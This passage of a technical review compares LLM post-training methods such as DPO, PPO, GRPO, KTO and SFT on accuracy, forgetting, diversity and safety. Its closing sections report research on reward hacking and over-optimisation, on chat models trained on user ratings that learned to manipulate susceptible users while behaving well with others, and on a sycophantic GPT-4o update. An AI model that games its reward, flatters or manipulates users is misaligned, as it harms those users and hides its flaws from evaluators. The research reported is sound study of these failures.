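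DPO's results also depend on the starting model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), DPO applied directly to an instruction-tuned Qwen model won 46.9% of comparisons with that original model. After an extra round of SFT, DPO won 82.0%, but SFT alone had already won 79.0%. On Gemma, the extra SFT raised DPO's win rate only from 47.1% to 54.2%. Some methods also have different training stages. ORPO, which combines SFT and preference learning in one loss, normally skips the separate SFT stage that DPO builds on, according to *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025).

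Several groups have since run many methods through a single pipeline.

### Seventeen algorithms on one small model

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), compared 17 algorithms using the same compute budget for each. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue. For each algorithm, they tried three learning rates, three weights for the KL penalty and three values of one setting specific to the method. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each algorithm's best model with the SFT model on 200 prompts.

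| Method | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, online | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68% | 58% |
| DRO | 61% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, and two methods need to differ by nearly 10 points for the gap to be statistically meaningful. DRO, PPO and KTO are therefore tied. GRPO, REINFORCE and DPO clearly beat PPO on summaries, but their leads of 9 or 10 points on dialogue are borderline. Spangher and colleagues also list IPO and best-of-N cloning among their top methods, but IPO barely beat SFT on dialogue.

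Their version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so its score is evidence about online DPO, not offline DPO. The score is consistent with the finding by Lanchantin and colleagues that online DPO and GRPO perform about equally well.

The judge matched the correct label only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that always gave the better answer would win just 70% of comparisons. DPO's 69% would then mean that its answers were almost always better than SFT's, which is hard to believe of a 2B model. Perhaps the judge is more accurate when one answer is much better, or perhaps the models learned to write what Gemma judges rate highly, since a smaller Gemma model supplied the reward during training. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that some models earned high rewards with degenerate text, including one that answered a request for a summary by repeating the fragment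 "increa".

The results for PPO and DRO also need some caution. The search for PPO covered the sampling temperature but not λ, which made a large difference to PPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. DRO's own regularisation weight was set to zero, the lowest value tried, in every set-up, which left a separate KL penalty to limit how far the policy moved. But Lucas Spangher also co-wrote the paper that introduced DRO, so any bias would presumably have helped it. DRO's lead over KTO in that paper shrank here to 4 points on summaries and disappeared on dialogue.

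### Four sizes of Qwen

All of those results come from one model size. Li's GSM8K experiments covered four sizes of instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 in about 240 runs, with the same optimiser and learning rate for every method. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems. Ordinary marking requires the answer in a set format, while lenient marking takes a number from anywhere in the text.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient marking |
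|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | | |

At 1.5B parameters, GRPO came first and SFT second. At 7B, where Li lacked the hardware for online training, every preference method beat SFT, and SimPO went from last to first. Li concludes that rankings depend on scale, so tests on small models don't predict which method will work best on larger ones.

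That advice is sensible, but more than size changes across the table. SFT trained on the worked solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference methods trained on pairs of the model's own answers. Good solutions help a model that gets 31% of problems right much more than one that already gets 76% right. So SFT may have fallen behind because its data were no longer better than what the stronger model could write itself.

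The 7B runs also used low-rank adapters, which train small added matrices and leave the original weights alone. To check whether this mattered, Li trained the 3B model with and without adapters and found little difference, with scores of 18.4% against 18.0% for SFT and 14.4% against 16.0% for DPO. But both versions used a learning rate of 10^−6. Chaudhry tried rates 10 to 100 times higher when searching for the best settings for rejection sampling with adapters. SFT's gain of 0.6 points at 7B could mean that training had hardly changed the model.

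Formatting accounts for some of the reversal. Under lenient marking at 7B, DPO leads and SimPO drops to fourth, level with SFT. (A lenient score can be lower than a strict one if the model keeps writing numbers after its answer.) At 3B, the untrained model scores 62.9% under lenient marking, compared with 44.3% after SFT, 42.9% after DPO and 40.6% after SimPO. After training, the model used the required format slightly more often but was apparently much worse at maths. The 3B results are therefore weak evidence about which method teaches maths best and about the effect of adapters.

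Random variation is another problem. A bug fed the data to the model in the same order whatever random seed Li chose, so repeated runs came out identical. Li fixed the bug and repeated the 1.5B runs three times per method, which confirmed the ranking, but did not check the 7B scores this way. At 1.5B, KTO's 2-point lead over DPO is about the size of the variation between KTO's own runs. SFT's 5-point lead over DPO is much less likely to be due to chance.

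GRPO's first place also depends on the version. The table shows the version that computes a probability ratio for each token. The variants GSPO and CISPO reached only 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B, and CISPO had most of its ratios clipped and numerical errors in its KL term. The developers who introduced these variants presumably got them to work, so the low scores are more likely due to the settings or the code than to the methods themselves. Li's software includes PPO, but the study reports no scores for it.

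### Twenty versions of DPO

Li also trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. None of the variants beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. A distributionally robust version scored 1.1 points higher, but a gap that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.44). Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

This doesn't show that the variants are equally good. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the p-value of 0.013 was above the 0.0026 threshold that Li set to allow for 19 comparisons, so the test neither confirms nor rules out a lead of that size. Li estimates that five runs are enough to detect a one-point difference, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Each variant also ran with its published default settings, which may not suit a small model learning maths.

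*PORT* (2024) tuned each method separately and still found DPO ahead on GSM8K, with 58.9% against 56.4% for IPO, 55.4% for ORPO and 54.6% for KTO. The evidence for standard DPO is weaker in general chat. When Ai2 tested DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO for *Tulu 3* (2024), only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall.

How SimPO compares with DPO depends heavily on the task. In the 225-run searches by Matrenok and colleagues, SimPO matched or beat DPO on chat but fell 8 points behind on programming problems. Together with Li's results on small models, this suggests that SimPO is riskier when answers are either right or wrong, though its default settings could explain Li's results.

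### Does the choice of method matter outside the training task?

Li's five 1.5B models scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, while scores for the same methods on GSM8K spanned 19.3 points. Li infers that the choice of method matters mainly on the task used for training.

The 0.54-point spread is smaller than the sampling error of a single score on 5,000 problems, so the order of the methods on MATH isn't meaningful. None of these models trained on MATH, so the result shows only that the methods transfer about equally well from school maths to competition maths. They might still differ if the models trained on competition maths. When Ji and colleagues trained models on such problems, the gap between the best and worst of rejection sampling, DPO, KTO and DRO was 6 points for Gemma and 10 for Qwen.

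### Comparing methods against a known judge

Benchmarks add noise of their own, because what a model learns from a preference dataset may have little to do with what the benchmark measures. Sun and colleagues avoided this by using the same reward model to label the preference pairs and score the results. To see how much difference this made, they tracked their measure and MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, throughout training in repeated runs on two datasets. Their measure rose steadily, while the MT-Bench score fluctuated.

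Among the offline methods, SimPO performed about as well as DPO. Its win rate over SFT was 1.1 points higher than DPO's for the 8B Llama and 2.1 points lower for the 70B. KTO's win rate was lower than DPO's by 4.7 and 12.8 points, respectively. Using four answers per prompt instead of two made no clear difference to the offline methods.

Sampling during training helped, but not with every loss. Online RLOO reached a win rate of 77.9% at 8B. At 70B it reached 78.5%, about 3 points below offline DPO, and several of its runs crashed. The online version of RPO was more stable and beat both. Because of the cost, the 70B online runs covered only 13% of the prompts, while the offline runs made a full pass.

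Sun and colleagues also repeated training for three rounds. They used the latest policy as the new reference model and, in the offline versions, drew new answers from it at the start of each round.

| Round | Offline DPO, 8B | Offline RPO, 70B | Online RPO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 75.9% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 76.1% | 85.2% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 90.3% | 90.1% |

At 70B, the offline method trailed the online one by 10 points at first but caught up by the third round, after two refreshes of its data. This supports the view that fresh answers matter more than continuous sampling, but later rounds also added new prompts, so the improvement isn't due to fresh answers alone. The judge that scored the models was also the one used to train them, so its scores reward every kind of optimisation and don't show whether people would like the results.

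### Causal reasoning, with PPO included

The largest gaps between methods appear in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* by Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), who trained models on 3,500 invented problems about cause and effect. In one, an outcome has a probability of 0.4358 under low traffic congestion and 0.0511 under high congestion, and the model must work out that the effect is the difference, 0.3847. Harder problems require adjusting for a third factor that influences both cause and outcome.

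Chen and colleagues' main model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. A short first round of SFT raised its accuracy from 27.2% to 51.0%. Accuracy then rose to 52.4% with DPO, 57.4% with KTO, 70.2% with further SFT, 92.1% with PPO and 93.5% with GRPO. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with other models.

| Model | Before training | DPO | SFT | GRPO |
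|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.1 | 6.7 | 41.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 15.4 | 37.3 | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from R1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 56.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from R1 | 27.2 | 52.4 | 70.2 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 72.7 | 91.6 |

The methods ranked in the same order every time, although GRPO's lead over SFT ranged from 9 to 30 points. The models trained with GRPO also depended less on the wording of the questions. Removing the line that named the type of effect to calculate lowered the 14B model's score by an average of 3.2 points with the two online methods and by 30.7 points with SFT.

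The offline methods had poor training data, however. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 wrote both answers in every DPO pair, so none came from the model being trained. It was given a worked solution when writing the preferred answer but not when writing the rejected one. If it consistently solved a problem without help, the researchers chose a long-winded or incomplete answer as the rejected one. DPO and KTO therefore sometimes trained the model to avoid correct answers. PPO and GRPO used the model's own attempts, and their reward checked final answers, as the test did. All five methods used the same number of problems, but the online methods must have used far more computation.

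Chaudhry's counting problems were a stricter test of online training. Rejection sampling used the best settings found in a search of 27 training runs, while GRPO used a published recipe unchanged. Each method drew 19,200 answers to the same 100 problems. GRPO still scored 8.4 points higher when the problems were easy and 9.2 points higher when they were mixed.

Chaudhry also tested whether GRPO had only taught the model to format its answers properly, a possible explanation for Li's results. With greedy decoding, the untrained model scored 67.3%, a version rewarded only for correct formatting scored 63.7%, and the version with a reward for correct answers scored 78.7%. With sampled answers, however, the format reward alone raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, so reporting only sampled accuracy could easily make better formatting look like better reasoning.

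### Why the rankings conflict

PPO scored within 1.4 points of GRPO on causal reasoning but trailed it by 17 points on summaries and 9 on dialogue. PPO's value model has to predict different kinds of reward on these tasks. A program can check a causal answer exactly, whereas a small reward model's score for a summary is noisy and easier to exploit. Spangher and colleagues also left λ out of their hyperparameter search. Neither study isolates the cause, but Wei and colleagues' more even results, which depended on batch size, make it unlikely that PPO always trails by this much.

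KTO's ranking is just as unsettled. It trailed DPO in tests by Spangher and colleagues, by Sun and colleagues, and by Li at 7B, but beat it by 5 points on causal reasoning. Its learning rate was 10^−6 in Li's runs and between 5 · 10^−7 and 7 · 10^−7 in Sun and colleagues', well below the starting point that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. Several of these studies also created KTO's labels by splitting up preference pairs. Sun and colleagues paired the best answer to each prompt with a random one, which KTO treated as undesirable even though it may have been good. The causal data had bad labels too, but KTO ignores examples that strongly conflict with what the model has learned, which may have helped it there. None of the studies tested KTO on ratings of single answers, the kind of data it was designed for.

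SFT beat DPO on causal reasoning. On school maths, it beat DPO with a 1.5B-parameter model but lost with a 7B one. Where SFT won, it trained the model to copy solutions clearly better than its own. A strong model can't get this advantage from most chat datasets.

Offline training sometimes scores higher than online training. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining. DPO improved this ability most, SFT moderately and GRPO only a little. The conclusion about GRPO applies only to models that rarely give the text's answer before training. GRPO can reward that answer only if the model samples it, whereas DPO's training pairs already contain it.

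## What do the methods do to safety, diversity and other abilities?

Training that raises a model's score on one task can also change how it responds to dangerous requests, how varied its answers are and how well it does other tasks. The four criteria and the accuracy rankings don't measure these effects.

### Five methods on one base model

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) started with a LLaMA 7B model already trained with SFT on general instructions. They trained copies of it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mix of general instructions and harmful requests. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then compared each answer with a reference answer and passed it if it was at least as good.

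The judge rated factuality, conciseness, safety and proactivity. A proactive answer to a harmful request refuses and also offers guidance or a better alternative. Human experts graded 1,920 answers by the same rules to check the judge, and agreed with it 98.4% of the time on safety and 84.8% on proactivity.

The table shows pass rates on unfamiliar data. Each figure is the average for two test sets that differ from the training data.

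| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.2% | 53.4% | 49.5% | 5.2% |
| PPO | 67.2% | 55.6% | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| DPO | 75.6% | 27.6% | 94.9% | 69.0% |
| KTO | 76.4% | 34.9% | 78.8% | 30.2% |
| ORPO | 71.6% | 48.5% | 70.3% | 21.0% |

The methods were much closer on familiar data, where factuality ranged from 74.0% to 79.7% and every method except SFT scored above 93% on safety. The large differences in safety appeared only on new kinds of request. On one unfamiliar set, PPO gave harmful answers to 2.0% of requests, DPO to 2.4%, KTO to 34.3% and ORPO to 45.8%. KTO may have been undertrained, because its learning rate was a fifth of the starting point that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

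Only the other methods trained on the safety data, so SFT's low safety score isn't a fair measure of the method. A better comparison is between PPO and best-of-16 sampling, which used PPO's reward model to pick from 16 of the SFT model's answers. Best-of-16 sampling still gave harmful answers to 73.9% of the same requests, down from 91.3% for a single SFT answer. If each of the 16 answers had independently had a 91.3% chance of being harmful, only about 23% of requests would have had no safe answer to pick. So either the SFT model complied with many requests nearly every time, or the reward model often scored a harmful answer highest. PPO did far better with the same reward model, probably because training can make rare refusals common.

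DPO and KTO led on factuality, perhaps partly because their answers were longer. Janiak and colleagues defined factuality as accuracy and completeness, which favours longer answers, and these were the two least concise methods. For summaries, they used a separate classifier for unsupported claims, on which PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored between 80.5% and 81.2%.

The base model is also a serious limitation. LLaMA 7B dates from 2023 and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the judge. A newer model may refuse most harmful requests even before preference training, which would leave less room for the methods to differ.

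### Diversity

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback helped a model generalise but made its answers less varied than SFT did. Janiak and colleagues found a weaker effect. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and averaged three measures of how much the answers differed. On familiar prompts, the scores ranged only from 0.459 for KTO to 0.485 for ORPO, with SFT at 0.469.

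On one of the three measures, which compares the meanings of the answers, DPO and KTO were less varied than SFT on all four test sets, while ORPO was more varied on all four. The paper groups PPO with the methods that reduce diversity, but in its results PPO was more varied than SFT on two of the four sets.

The sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, affected diversity far more than the training method did. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 increased SFT's diversity score from 0.135 to 0.469. A developer who wants more varied wording can therefore get much of it without retraining.

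Once training has made a way of solving a problem very unlikely, raising the temperature can't easily restore it. In Zhu and colleagues' maths experiments, for example, training only on right answers reduced the number of problems the model could solve when given 256 attempts at each. A model's answers can therefore look varied while covering fewer solutions.

### Does online training forget less?

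A model that learns a new task can lose old abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. When the new task is pleasing human raters, the loss is sometimes called the alignment tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured this loss in a 3-billion-parameter model during repeated rejection sampling. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. The best remedy they found was to average the model's weights from before and after training, which recovered some of the lost ability but lowered the reward somewhat.

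Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested SFT against GRPO on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. As GRPO improved on the new task, scores on six older benchmarks hardly changed. SFT's gains came with substantial losses on those benchmarks, especially in maths. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

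One hypothesis is that forgetting depends on how far the model moves on the new task, measured by KL divergence, and that online training tends to find a solution close to the original model. Suppose a model gives one right answer, R1, 20% of the time, another, R2, 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Online training reinforces the right answers the model already gives, so in the ideal case it ends with R1 at 80% and R2 at 20%. SFT on a teacher that always writes R2 ends with R2 at 100%. Both trained models are always right, but the KL divergence from the original model is 1.39 after online training and 3.00 after SFT.

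Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small task, so that they could train a network to completion many times. They taught a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the label for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how much the weights changed explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

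A further experiment used labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the original network's own predictions. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is the best evidence that forgetting depends more on the training target than on the algorithm, although nobody can construct such labels exactly for a language model.

A further test separated the effect of the answers' source from the effect of training on wrong answers. An online method that trained only on right answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an offline variant of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT, even though it also trained on wrong answers. All of SimPO's training answers came from sources other than the model being trained, so this result may not apply to offline training on a model's own answers.

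*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) found the same pattern in larger models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU exam questions with SFT raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss on other tasks. Adding or removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

They also found that training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new answers at the start of each pass over the data largely prevented it. The second approach is the batched on-policy training described earlier, and it takes much less compute than sampling at every update.

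The first of those results is hard to reconcile with the KL explanation. One round of rejection sampling that keeps every correct answer trains the model toward the closest policy that is always right, so it should forget very little. Across the experiments, KL divergence and forgetting had a correlation of only 0.52. In one case, a 1.5B Qwen trained on its own answers had a KL divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points, while a copy trained on another model's answers had a KL divergence of 9.2 and lost 11.9.

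### Other explanations

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a two-part model of forgetting, with one part for old behaviour and one for new. SFT on new data alone drives the weight on the old part to zero, because none of that data shows the old behaviour. If a fraction of the data does show it, the old part's final weight equals that fraction. Mixing in old examples is therefore an alternative to online training if the developer still has them and knows which abilities to protect.

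The choice of teacher also affects how much a model forgets during SFT. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on solutions written by Qwen3-32B made a 12B Gemma model forget much more broadly than a 14B Qwen model, presumably because the solutions were less like Gemma's own. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

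*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changes the weights much more than reinforcement learning does, and suggests that SFT can overwrite what a model learned from earlier reinforcement learning. This would help explain why developers usually run SFT first. But the size of the weight changes was a poor predictor of forgetting in the digit experiment, so it probably doesn't fully explain forgetting.

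Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads that a 3B Qwen model relied on for chemistry questions. After two passes over the data, the model still used 72.5% of those heads with reinforcement learning and 59.0% with SFT. The model trained with reinforcement learning also retained more old abilities despite a larger KL divergence. This seems to contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, but their claim concerns divergence on the new task, and Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks. Their reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so the experiment didn't compare the two methods as alternatives.

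### How much of the forgetting comes from the settings?

The strongest objection is that SFT caused so much forgetting because researchers trained the models too aggressively. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, changing only SFT's learning rate and batch size. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

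| New task | Method | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT, original settings | 5 · 10^−5 | 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| MMLU | SFT, gentler settings | 1 · 10^−5 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 5 · 10^−6 | 32 | +12.0 | −1.2 |
| IFEval | SFT, original settings | 5 · 10^−5 | 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| IFEval | SFT, gentler settings | 5 · 10^−6 | 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
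| IFEval | GRPO | 5 · 10^−6 | 32 | +21.4 | −2.0 |

The lower learning rate and smaller batch removed the forgetting on MMLU and also improved the new skill. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in some runs, but found that the model learned too little. The smaller batch probably explains the different result, since going from 128 examples to 16 gives eight times as many updates in each pass over the data. In the original comparison, SFT's learning rate was also ten times GRPO's, so part of the apparent advantage of online training came from a smaller step size.

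Online training still has some advantage. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, even the gentler SFT lost 2.7 and 3.9 points on other tasks, while GRPO lost 0.1 and 0.3. Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that is given the good answer guides the model's own attempts. When both methods were tuned for learning and retention, they did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. On bar exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

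Safety also suffered. After SFT on the bar exam questions, the model's score on a test of handling harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2%, though nothing in the training data was about safety. With self-distillation instead, it fell to 70.9%. Most of the forgetting appeared on tests like this one, where the model has to write an answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. The model may therefore still have some of the knowledge it appears to have lost, but be worse at expressing it.

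Comparisons between SFT and offline preference methods have the same problem. In Zhang and colleagues' multilingual *CROCO* experiments, SFT on translated answers lost up to 11.3 points, while DPO on the model's own answers never lost more than 1.3. This shows that offline training needn't cause much forgetting. But SFT's learning rate was 40 times DPO's, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the difference is due to the method.

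Online training is less likely than SFT to damage a model's other abilities when the developer doesn't test for damage. But a developer who tests those abilities while choosing the settings can often retain them similarly well with SFT, so the evidence supports a weaker claim than the early papers made. Joshi and colleagues found that testing on three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, maths and harmful prompts, led to the same choice of settings as testing on their full suite of nine.

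### Reward hacking with and without a reward model

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. The result is over-optimisation, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality levels off or falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this by using one reward model in place of human judgment and training a second to imitate it. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the scores from the first.

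DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and a third offline method, SLiC, using seven values of β for each. As the policy moved further from the reference model, its win rate against human-written summaries rose and then fell. With a small β, the model was often at its best after a quarter of one pass over the data.

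A formula from the earlier work on reinforcement learning fits these results fairly well:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the true reward, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

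DPO probably over-optimises because its loss doesn't constrain answers missing from the data. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation, as expected from its finite target margin, and the largest model was less prone to it than the smallest. Penalising length did not solve the problem, although overly long answers are one of its symptoms.

Over-optimisation is also hard to spot in offline training. In DPO, the loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward in ranking pairs both had little relation to the quality of the model's answers. Developers therefore have to sample and judge answers during training, even if the method needs no sampling.

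Newer results show the same weakness in online training with a learned reward. In Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiments and the 2026 experiments with flipped labels, the policy could get worse as it trained on the reward model's mistakes.

### Learning from users' approval

User ratings raise a different problem, because a reward can accurately record what users liked and still be a bad goal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train chat models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom responded well to manipulation. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

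The shared objective explains why such a small minority is enough. Suppose a model gives a manipulative answer 1% of the time and an honest one otherwise. Every user rates the honest answer 0.5 on average. Susceptible users rate the manipulative answer 1, and everyone else rates it 0. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy depends on what the prompt reveals about the user.

| What the prompt reveals | Average rating of manipulation | Ideal probability of manipulation |
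|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.02 | 0.008% |
| The user is susceptible | 1 | 60% |
| The user is not susceptible | 0 | 0.007% |

If the model can't tell users apart, training almost eliminates manipulation. If it can, the 2% figure doesn't affect the result, because the objective has a separate solution for each prompt. In that case, a test on typical users would not reveal the manipulation.

This problem is not specific to KTO. PPO and DRO would have the same ideal policy if they trained on the same ratings, and DPO would learn similar behaviour from pairs labelled by susceptible users. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, which was trained with reinforcement learning. An update released in April 2025 flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings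 from ChatGPT users, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had made several other changes at the same time, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

The feedback therefore determines what the model is rewarded for, and the algorithm affects how far and how fast the model moves toward it. In the example, raising β to 0.5 would lower the optimal probability of manipulating a susceptible user from 60% to 2.7%, but the model would also learn less from useful ratings. KTO has no such limit on how far the model moves if the labels always agree.

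Changing the feedback addresses the cause more directly, but Williams and colleagues found that it isn't reliable either. They tried mixing in safety training and using another language model to filter out manipulative answers. Both helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.
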